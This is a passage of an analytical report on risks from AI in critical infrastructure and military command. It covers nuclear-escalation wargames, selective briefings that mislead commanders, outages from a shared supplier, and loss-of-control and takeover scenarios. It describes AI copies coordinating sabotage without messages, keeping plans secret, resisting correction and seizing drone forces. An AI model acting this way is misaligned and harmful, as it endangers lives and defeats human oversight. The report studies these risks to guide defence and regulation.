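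| Model | Wins in 12 games against other models | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That probably overstates how often the models used them, because the count includes every option higher on the scale, and some of those are threats. But no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves also did little to deter the other side, which backed down only a quarter of the time.

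GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. If the appearances were independent, a split like this would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 twice picked a lesser but still extreme option, which the accident rule then raised to all-out war.

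The games can show that a tendency exists and that an ordinary test might miss it. GPT-5.2 would have seemed almost too restrained to anyone who tested it only without deadlines, much as the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat seemed well behaved in conversation. But the games don't measure how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Claude threatened strategic strikes most often and also won most often, and a model might have escalated just to win, because the states were fictional, the rules rewarded winning and no lives were at stake.

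Payne's tournament had no human players to compare with the models. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies examine what a model would decide, but Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In real command, a model is much more likely to affect the decision through the information it gives the people who make it.

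### When advice becomes the decision

The corps that Probasco studied wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared the work, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. In that time, a person can check whether a picture shows a tank, but not whether the tank's crew has surrendered or whether there is a school behind a nearby wall.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a more extreme case in *+972 Magazine* in 2024. Intelligence officers told him that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and said Lavender was a database whose information analysts had to check independently. If the officers were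 right, Lavender was in practice making most of the decisions. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the rules should treat software that runs the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right.

An AI can also steer a commander without recommending anything. Suppose 20 independent reports arrive in a crisis. Four suggest that a rival is preparing to attack, and 16 suggest that it is holding an exercise. Each report is twice as likely to arrive if the explanation it supports is true. Reading $a$ reports that point to an attack and $b$ that point to an exercise then multiplies the odds of an attack by $2^{a-b}$.

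A commander who began with even odds and read all 20 reports would conclude that an exercise was $2^{12}=4{,}096$ times as likely as an attack. If the AI instead selected five reports for its briefing, including all four alarming ones, the commander would conclude that an attack was $2^{4-1}=8$ times as likely as an exercise, although every report was genuine. Real reports often repeat one another, so the two estimates would differ by less, but the commander could still reach the wrong conclusion.

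An AI might learn to select reports this way without planning to start a war. If analysts had graded its practice briefings and penalized a missed attack far more than a false alarm, leaving out reassuring reports would have been the safe choice. In a slow crisis, staff could catch this by reading a random sample of what the AI had omitted, or by having a second team brief the commander without it, but they could hardly do either in eight minutes. Petrov had the satellite readings in front of him, whereas the Ohio grid operators in 2003 did not know that their alarms had stopped.

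### What stands between a bad briefing and a war

Sceptics can fairly reply that a misleading briefing is a long way from a nuclear launch. An AI has no launch codes and cannot turn a key. The two officers in an American missile control centre have to act together, and normally a crew in a second centre has to act as well. These procedures protect well against an AI that tries to launch missiles by itself, but they do nothing if the president believes a false warning and orders a launch, because everyone would then be following a valid order.

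Other commands might notice the mistake. According to the National Security Archive, computer errors at several US headquarters in 1979 produced warnings that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The United States began preparing its bombers, but radar and satellite reports then showed the alarm was false. If a misaligned AI wrote false briefings at one headquarters, reports from the others would contradict it in the same way, provided they had their own sensors and didn't rely on the same AI.

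Officers have also refused to use nuclear weapons. The same account describes a Soviet submarine that US ships forced to dive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Its captain thought war had broken out and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, but one of the three officers who had to agree refused. This is only partly reassuring, because armed forces don't select missile crews for their willingness to refuse. In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him. The known cases are also a biased sample, because nobody would have survived to record a crisis in which every check failed.

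In quiet times these obstacles probably make a nuclear war caused by an AI's advice very unlikely. They are much weaker in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and have the least time to check what they are told. A rival's nuclear weapons give a leader a strong reason not to attack, but also a reason to launch quickly if an attack seems to be coming, before the leader's own weapons are destroyed.

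### Deaths and lasting control

If the checks failed, the deaths would far exceed the threshold for a mass-casualty catastrophe. Toon and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a war between India and Pakistan with about 250 nuclear weapons could kill 50 to 125 million people, not counting deaths from any famine that smoke from burning cities might cause. RAND considers it unlikely that even a much larger nuclear war would kill everyone. No other function has to fail first, and the AI would need only ordinary ability, since a few misleading paragraphs at the wrong moment might be enough. Falling back to manual control offers no protection, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

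A targeting system without nuclear weapons would have to run much longer to do as much harm. Even Lavender's list of 37,000 names is less than 4 per cent of a million. People would have weeks or months to stop such a system, though it might start a conflict between nuclear powers before they did.

Conventional forces would be more useful than nuclear weapons to an AI taking lasting control, because a nuclear war would probably destroy much of what the AI needs to keep running. In each of the other functions, people could eventually drive to the substation, load the lorries themselves or cut the power to the data centre, but an AI that commanded enough armed force could stop them. Human soldiers might not cooperate, however. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three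 days.

Armed drones would not refuse orders, so every task that moves from soldiers to drones removes some people who could, even with no AI in charge. In 2026 the Pentagon is combining its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star headquarters, which it wants in operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Nothing in the plan puts an AI in charge.

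For now, an AI could not keep such a force going for long. Small drones fly for minutes or hours before they need a fresh battery, and people load the weapons, repair the motors and make the parts. An AI that seized control of a drone fleet might hold a base for a few days. To hold a country, it would also need the supply system behind the fleet, or enough people willing to run that system for the AI. The manual override in the Senate's draft would make even holding a base for a few days unlikely, provided it worked without going through the AI.

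## One AI model or cloud provider behind many functions

When one function fails, people normally use the others to recover. Puerto Rico received fuel and generators from the mainland, and shops that UNFI could not supply phoned other wholesalers. Much of this help would disappear in a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. AI could make such failures more common, because companies in different industries buy the same few models and run them in the same few clouds (data centres that rent out computing).

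### How light use adds up

Suppose a grid operator uses a language model only to summarise alarms, a hospital uses the same model to write up patients' notes, and a food wholesaler uses it to adjust orders after storm warnings. Each could manage without it for a day, so none has delegated much. But a fault in the model would reach all three at once, and their emergency plans probably rely on one another, because the hospital is counting on deliveries and the wholesaler on electricity.

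A company can also depend on a model it never chose. Reed and colleagues describe a chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more firms adapt it for an industry, and the business that uses it may know little about weaknesses found earlier in the chain. If a company buys software from ten suppliers, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of having built on a particular model, the chance that at least one did is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97 per cent. Thapa and colleagues point out that otherwise unrelated organisations may also share training data, software libraries and update channels.

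Some of the best figures on shared AI suppliers come from finance. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. "High-materiality" systems are the ones that matter most to a firm. In the regulators' 2024 survey, the top three suppliers already made up 44 per cent of all the model suppliers firms named, up from 18 per cent in 2022.

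The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models went to Anthropic, 27 per cent to OpenAI and 21 per cent to Google. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so its figures warrant some caution. The cloud market is a little less concentrated. In October 2025, Retail Banker International put Amazon's share at up to 30 per cent, Microsoft's at about 20 per cent and Google's at 13 per cent.

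If three functions each picked a supplier at random, in proportion to market shares $s_i$, the chance that at least two would pick the same one is

$$3\sum_i s_i^2 - 2\sum_i s_i^3$$

This comes to about 65 per cent with Menlo's shares and about 37 per cent with the cloud shares. The chance that all three would pick the same supplier is 9 per cent for models and 4 per cent for clouds. But real companies tend to buy what their competitors buy rather than choose at random, so a supplier with a modest share of the whole market can supply nearly all of one industry.

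### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that monitors companies' computers for intruders. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. The company frequently sends new detection rules without changing the program that reads them.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months, because the tests and the first rules all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look for the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. Its checking software was also written for 21 values, so it approved the rule.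 On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st value, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had not tried the rule on a small group of customers first. It replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

The CrowdStrike outage led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and also hit banks, government offices, factories and ports. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned the internet services of 2,232 US hospitals and detected disruption at 759. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. More than half of the hospital services recovered within six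 hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. The study measured lost services, so it can't show how many patients were harmed.

Tully and colleagues write that somebody had to repair each computer in person, but one group of nine hospitals in North Carolina had an easier time. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, count 8,647 crashes there, affecting about 60 per cent of the group's devices. Rebooting fixed most of the affected devices once the corrected file was available. Staff repaired 729 by hand, starting each one in a restricted mode, sometimes with a recovery key, and deleting the faulty file. Most devices were working again within 24 hours. The timing was also lucky, because the crashes came at night, when too few people were using the patient records system for all its servers to be in use.

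*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimates that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted about a quarter of the 500 largest US companies and cost the group $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft's. That is nearly four times the threshold for Stix and colleagues' Bounded loss of control, although the outage involved no loss of control. Healthcare companies lost $1.94 billion and banks lost $1.15 billion. Claims Journal notes that these two industries bore 57 per cent of the losses but had only 20 per cent of the revenue. CrowdStrike had 15 per cent of its market in 2023, but Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage affected every airline in the group.

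### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

The Amazon failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that many of the company's other services use. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. Automated programs update the addresses as Amazon adds and removes machines. One program, the Planner, writes new lists of addresses, and three copies of another, the Enactor, put the lists into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations so that the work can continue if one fails.

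AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), by Amazon's cloud division, explains what went wrong:

1. One Enactor ran into long delays while applying a list. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, and did not check again.
2. Meanwhile a faster Enactor applied a much newer list and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new list with its old one.
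4. The fast Enactor's clean-up deleted the old list. Because that list was now in use, every address for the service vanished.
5. The deletion left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The addresses were missing for a little over two and a half hours, but customers had problems for more than 14. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages Amazon's servers lost its connection to many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts expired and went back into the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this, and eventually held back new requests and restarted the managing machines a few at a time. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because new servers had not yet received their network settings, and engineers had to turn off part of that automation too.

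Amazon's engineers also had to restore some of their internal tools before they could continue the repair, and for almost three hours customers could not open a support case. The fault was in Virginia, but MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem* reports that it affected more than 1,000 companies worldwide and lists British banks and the UK tax authority among the unreachable services. Saudi Gazette's *Amazon services showing 'signs of recovery'* (2025) adds National Rail, and OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) mentions the messaging app Signal and Amazon's own doorbell cameras.

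Having three Enactors didn't prevent the outage because the flaw was in how they interacted. Neither this outage nor CrowdStrike's involved misalignment, but if a widely used model were misaligned, people would have to switch it off, which would cause an outage on a similar scale for its users. That outage could also last much longer, because a developer might need months to train a new model if the older versions had the same flaw, whereas CrowdStrike replaced one file in 78 minutes. The decision to switch the model off would be harder to make if more functions depended on it.

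### How often several functions would fail together

Suppose that each of three functions has a chance $p$ of 1 per cent a year of failing badly. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year with probability $0.01^3$, or once in a million years. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each function's failures has a cause that hits all three. The probability becomes

$$P = \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^3$$

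| Share of failures with a common cause | All three fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| 1% | Once in about 10,000 years |
| 10% | Once in about 1,000 years |
| 50% | Once in about 200 years |

The actual difference is even larger, because independent failures in the same year would rarely overlap. If each failure lasted a week, three would overlap about once in 900 million years. A common cause would start all three together, so if it accounted for 10 per cent of each function's failures, they would still overlap about once in 1,000 years. If the same cause affected ten functions, all ten would fail together just as often.

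Nobody has measured $\beta$ for AI. Nuclear engineers often start by assuming a $\beta$ of 0.1 for sets of identical backup equipment. A power grid and a payment system have much less in common, so their $\beta$ should be lower unless the same AI makes important decisions in both.

Sharing a supplier doesn't by itself make each function fail more often. In the example, each still fails once a century, and a large supplier may well be more reliable than the systems it replaces. Suppose moving to one supplier halves each function's failure rate to 0.5 per cent a year but raises the common-cause share from 10 to 50 per cent. Each function then fails half as often, but all three fail together about once in 400 years instead of once in 1,000. No customer would see this increase in its own records. It matters because failures do more damage when they happen together. Filling stations can't pump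 fuel for the lorries without electricity, and people may start to hoard if payments fail while deliveries are already failing.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying models from several developers would keep a wrong decision from spreading only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 71 models in pairs on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses.

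Models from the same company tended to agree more, perhaps because they share training data or flaws inherited from an earlier model. But more accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Both sets of questions draw on the MMLU test, and Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that more than 6 per cent of its questions contain errors, such as a wrong official answer. When two models both give the right answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, the scoring counts a shared error. Such cases will make up a larger share of the recorded errors of better models, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement. It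 can't explain all of it, because Kim and colleagues found the same link when 20 models rated job applicants and the researchers compared the models' ratings with their own.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model that always ranked applicants the same way, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20 per cent, much lower than with a single model but far higher than with independent choices. Even good judges should agree to some extent, since some applicants really are unsuitable.

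Shared errors also weaken safety checks. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same one. A developer that uses a competitor's model to test its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

These results apply less broadly to critical functions than the percentages suggest. Two models can give the same wrong answer only if people ask them the same question, and a grid operator and a hospital mostly ask different ones. The danger is greater among competitors, such as wholesalers reading the same storm warning or trading agents that all sell on the same news. A shared error could disrupt several functions on the same day only if something affected all of them, such as an update, a particular date or the outbreak of a war.

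### Shared errors and coordinated copies

Copies of one model in the power grid and in warehouses could fail on the same day because of a shared error, even if none of them had a wrong goal or any information about the others. These copies would not protect one another, and people could repair the functions one at a time.

Copies that deliberately worked together would be much more dangerous. They could wait for the worst moment, such as a severe cold spell, when one copy could cut power to a control centre while another, in logistics, held up fuel for the centre's generators. They would need a common goal, which copies of one misaligned model might well have, and a way to coordinate. Because copies reason alike, each might expect the others to act on the same public event, so they would not have to exchange messages.

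Some safety researchers already plan for collusion between copies of a model. In *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024), one copy of GPT-4 checks another copy's code for deliberate flaws. The researchers assumed that the two copies might collude, and one of their defences was to plant known flaws and see whether the checker reported them. But they had instructed the model to behave badly, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether copies at different companies would conspire unprompted.

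Copies of one AI model are so alike that if one kept a plan secret, most of the others probably would too. Secrecy would be hard for AI of ordinary ability if the copies behaved independently. If 1,000 copies took part and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, the chance that none did would be $0.99^{1000}$, about one in 23,000.

### Rules for suppliers

In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a set of proposals by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for AI in critical infrastructure. They compare the spread of AI to utilities' move in the 1990s to start connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle with. They propose applying to AI the practices that have made other advanced technologies safer to use in critical systems. Their proposals are for federal and state governments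 as well as companies, and they stress that the measures have to come soon, before changing course becomes too expensive. They also expect AI to displace workers, leaving fewer people who could step in.

Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure and AI would depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If operators needed AI to restart the grid after a blackout, and the data centres needed the grid, the operators would have to restart it before the data centres' backup fuel ran out. They would need a restart plan that people can carry out without AI, just as a black start begins with power stations that need no outside electricity.

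Another proposal would have the US government designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. It comes from a paper by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described in SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The change would help protect AI companies from attackers, but it would do less to protect their customers from a misaligned model.

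Finance has the most developed binding rules for suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to assess whether they rely too much on one technology supplier, and to plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. The European Supervisory Authorities also designate suppliers as critical, which lets them inspect those companies and fine them for refusing to cooperate. Their first list, in November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None was mainly a developer of AI models.

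The UK's regime for "critical third parties" is similar but newer. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee them jointly. The first four, covered from 13 July 2026, were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). The Treasury added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). The regulators are taking comments until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of the oversight (Financial News, 2026, *Regulators seek views on how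 to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

Both regimes therefore cover AI mainly through the cloud providers that host it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to AI models, so regulators can ask how well those services would survive a failure. But the rules are mostly about keeping services running, and a misaligned model that answered every request on time would meet that standard. Neither regime covers grids, food wholesalers or hospitals, although they would benefit if the rules made cloud services more reliable.

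### Using several models

Keeping a second model from a different developer is an obvious remedy, and it can work well against outages. Parametrix found that software companies suffered less than most from the CrowdStrike update because their cloud machines mainly run Linux and the faulty file crashed only Windows. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, though the copies were slightly out of date.

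However, the second model must not share any infrastructure with the first. Two models from rival developers would both stop if they ran in the same data centre and it failed. Switching also requires spare capacity. If a supplier with 40 per cent of the market failed and all its customers moved to the other suppliers, those suppliers would have to handle two-thirds more work than usual. They could do so only if they normally used no more than 60 per cent of their capacity, and few companies leave that many expensive chips idle. Critical functions would therefore need guaranteed priority over other customers.

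A second model helps less against wrong decisions. Suppose two models each get 5 per cent of decisions wrong, and a person investigates whenever they disagree. An error goes unnoticed only if both models make the same one. Suppose that happens in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong. If the models erred independently, errors would go unnoticed in $0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.6$, or 0.15 per cent, of decisions. But if the second model erred in 40 per cent of the cases where the first did, the figure would be $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or 1.2 per cent. That is eight times the rate for independent errors, though still about a quarter of the error rate of one model alone. The 40 per cent is invented, and a company would have to measure it for its own decisions.

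More models bring diminishing returns. When the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their ratings reduces random error only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study with the title *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By this formula, a correlation of 0.44 would be enough to reduce nine judges to two. It also cites a paper by Josef Chen on 67 frontier models, which refers to a "co-failure ceiling". No method of choosing among models' answers can find the right one if every model is wrong.

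A backup that doesn't use a language model may be better than a second AI model. A wholesaler could fall back on a fixed ordering rule, and a grid operator on conventional software and a trained crew. These would work less well than a second model on an ordinary day, but they are much less likely to fail at the same time as the first model, or for the same reason.

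## Broad delegation or deep delegation in a few functions

The number of functions AI controls would be a poor measure of danger, because functions differ so much in how fast they can do harm and how soon people could regain control of them.

| Function | Speed of harm | Possible deaths | Time for people to take over | Institutions involved | Does control spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Seconds to a blackout, weeks to mass deaths | Hundreds in past blackouts, over a million in a year-long national one | Hours to days | About 140 US control centres | Partly, since everything needs power |
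| Clearing and payments | Minutes to days | Over a million only if payments stopped for months in several countries | Hours for a repair, but no manual substitute | One or two main payment systems per currency | Little, since banks check every payment |
| Logistics | Days to weeks | Over a million if deliveries stayed very low for many weeks | Almost at once, at reduced capacity | Thousands of firms | Little |
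| Chipmaking | Months to years | Few directly | Weeks to restart a plant, years to build one | One dominant company | Partly, by denying chips to rivals |
| AI research | No direct harm | None directly | A day to switch off, months to check the code | A few companies | Yes, to every function that uses the models |
| Military command | Minutes | Tens of millions or more | No time after a nuclear launch | Nine nuclear-armed states | Yes, by keeping people away from the rest |
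| Shared AI supplier | Minutes | Depends on the functions it serves | Hours for an outage, months for a new model | Three developers with most of the market | Yes, to every function that uses it |

Only military command could kill millions before anyone had time to react. Losing the grid, payments or logistics could kill that many only if people failed to restore them for weeks or months.

Having more institutions makes a catastrophe less likely if an AI would need to control most of them to cause it, but more likely if one is enough. An AI would have to run most of a country's control centres to black out the whole country, but a single government could start a nuclear war. Suppose each institution had an independent 5 per cent chance of handing its decisions to a badly misaligned AI. On average, seven of the 140 US control centres would do so, far too few for a national blackout. But the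 chance that at least one of the nine nuclear-armed states would do so is $1-0.95^9$, or 37 per cent. The grid loses the protection of having many control centres if they all use the same model, because a single flaw could then make them all fail.

### The case for breadth

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same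 of a state that lives on taxes from AI.

This suggests that people could reverse a partial delegation. If AI ran only the grid and the warehouses, the government would still depend on voters, taxpayers and soldiers, and it could order the companies to rehire their staff. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that economy, state and culture will reliably correct one another. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes, so a problem in the economy can spread to the state. Remedies can backfire too. If a government taxed AI companies to support everyone who had lost a job, people would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

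The scenario doesn't need a misaligned AI, because each system could do exactly what its owner asked while people as a whole lost their influence. The argument therefore gives good reason to fear broad delegation, but it doesn't show that a misaligned AI would need broad delegation to do lasting harm.

How long people could still get their way by refusing to work depends on how many of them the economy needs. Suppose it has nine machine workers for every person, everything it makes takes equal amounts of every kind of task, and AI can do a fraction $x$ of the tasks. Until $x$ reaches 0.9, every person who walks out reduces output. After that, the machines stay fully busy as long as a fraction

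$$\frac{9(1-x)}{x}$$

of people keep working, and output falls by less than a tenth if everyone else walks out. That fraction is 47 per cent when AI can do 95 per cent of tasks, 9 per cent when it can do 99 per cent, and under 1 per cent when it can do 99.9 per cent.

People would keep nearly all of this power until AI could do most of the work, and then lose it quickly. They might get no warning from their pay, because in models of this kind wages rise as long as people are the bottleneck and collapse once they aren't. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection with the same pattern. The calculation assumes that anyone can do any job. In reality, a few thousand people with rare skills, such as engineers in chip plants, might keep their power much longer than everyone else.

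The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects AI to be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than at doing what people really want. For example, a police force run by AI might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Training might also produce some AI systems that seek influence, since behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. These systems would make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would make a few systems misbehave, their failures would set off others, and people would depend on too many of the failing systems to manage without them. If people had been good at fixing small failures, they might not have seen one large enough to alarm them before then.

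In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared broad delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. After such delegation, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to undo it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also predicts that people will eventually be unable to remove AI from infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, as a result of many small decisions that each saved some time or money.

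These accounts assume that AI spreads widely before it becomes dangerous. Christiano thinks that the faster AI improves, the less likely this is, and that if progress is very fast, the same basic problems would arise inside a single AI lab.

### The case for depth

People can use some functions to correct others, but this often works in only one direction. Dockworkers couldn't retake an army the way soldiers could retake a port, for example. An AI that controlled the few functions people would use to correct the rest might not need to control the rest to cause a catastrophe.

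This is a good reason to focus on infrastructure, the military and AI research, which Stix and colleagues single out as high-stakes settings. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they say that people should never give AI direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes cloud platforms among critical environments. An AI with access to one could create new computing resources, which would help it copy itself. Crisis planners also need to prepare for both broad and deep delegation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts loss-of-control scenarios partly by whether AI's deployment is concentrated or diffuse.

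Deep delegation seems closest to happening in AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" for the process by which AI companies delegate all their research and development to agents, including safety assessments and deployment decisions. Agents begin as assistants. As they improve, the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks, and competition pushes companies to delegate those too, until no human remains in the loop. Pistillo and colleagues consider this a major potential cause of loss of control.

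Handoff at one company would be very deep delegation in a very small part of the economy. The company would still buy its electricity from a utility, and a court could still order it to stop. Unless the research produced a superintelligence, the agents would need a way to keep people from enforcing that order. They might have one if the armed forces used the company's models.

Formal authority over an AI may also give people little real control. Thapa and colleagues reviewed AI in critical infrastructure and concluded that the people nominally in charge may lack effective control during an incident. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Their attempt to respond also fails because it depends on the same automated systems.

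*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a useful way to think about this. To be in control of something, people must be able to do four things:

- set goals and change them;
- observe what is happening, decide and act;
- respond to whatever conditions are likely to arise;
- keep those who work for them pursuing compatible goals.

A heating system that copes with mild weather may still fail in a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature once a year is useless however powerful it is. Similarly, a government might be able to overrule its AI on an ordinary day but not during a war. The paper also distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. An army may be able to retake a power station from an AI, but its commanders may be too afraid of a blackout to give the order.

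### RAND's case against extinction

In 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND studied a much more extreme outcome, human extinction. Their hypothesis, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it with scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

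Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI with all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably still leave survivors, because the explosions could not reach everyone, the fallout could not cover all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. They considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat. But even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, though a large enough release of much more potent greenhouse gases could. An AI could not cause extinction in any of these ways by accident.

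According to Vermeer and colleagues, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause extinction. The two outcomes that matter most for critical functions require much less.

| RAND's condition for extinction | For a mass-casualty catastrophe | For a lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The AI aims to kill everyone | Unnecessary, since an error could be enough | Unnecessary, though the AI must resist correction |
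| It controls key physical systems | Necessary, unless it can mislead the people who do | Necessary |
| It can persuade people and hide what it is doing | Unnecessary if the harm is fast | Probably necessary until it has enough force |
| It can keep going without people | Unnecessary | Unnecessary if people keep working for it |

Doubts about extinction have little bearing on the risk of a mass-casualty catastrophe, because a million people are only about 0.012 per cent of humanity. The RAND report, covered in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, describes three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could put AI into the decision chain, an AI could deceive leaders with false messages or manipulated data, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons systems. The report found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction,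 but all of them could kill millions.

Critics of the study reply that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could meet the remaining conditions over centuries, or never kill anyone. Conquerors rarely win by killing everyone who might resist. On 14 May 1940, German bombs killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch commander surrendered that evening, though the country had about nine million people. The bombing alone does not explain the surrender, because the German army had already overrun much of the country.

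The reply is right that an AI could gain control long before extinction, but it doesn't explain how the AI would do so.

### The smallest sets that would be enough

Engineers who study accidents look for "minimal cut sets", which are combinations of failures that together would cause an accident but would not be enough if any one of them were missing. The same idea applies to the functions a misaligned AI controls.

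| Outcome | Smallest set under the AI's control | What else would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Over a million deaths | Warnings or intelligence briefings in one nuclear-armed state | In a crisis, leaders launch before anyone corrects the AI |
| Over a million deaths | The grid and its protective equipment across most of a large country | Crews fail to restore power for many months |
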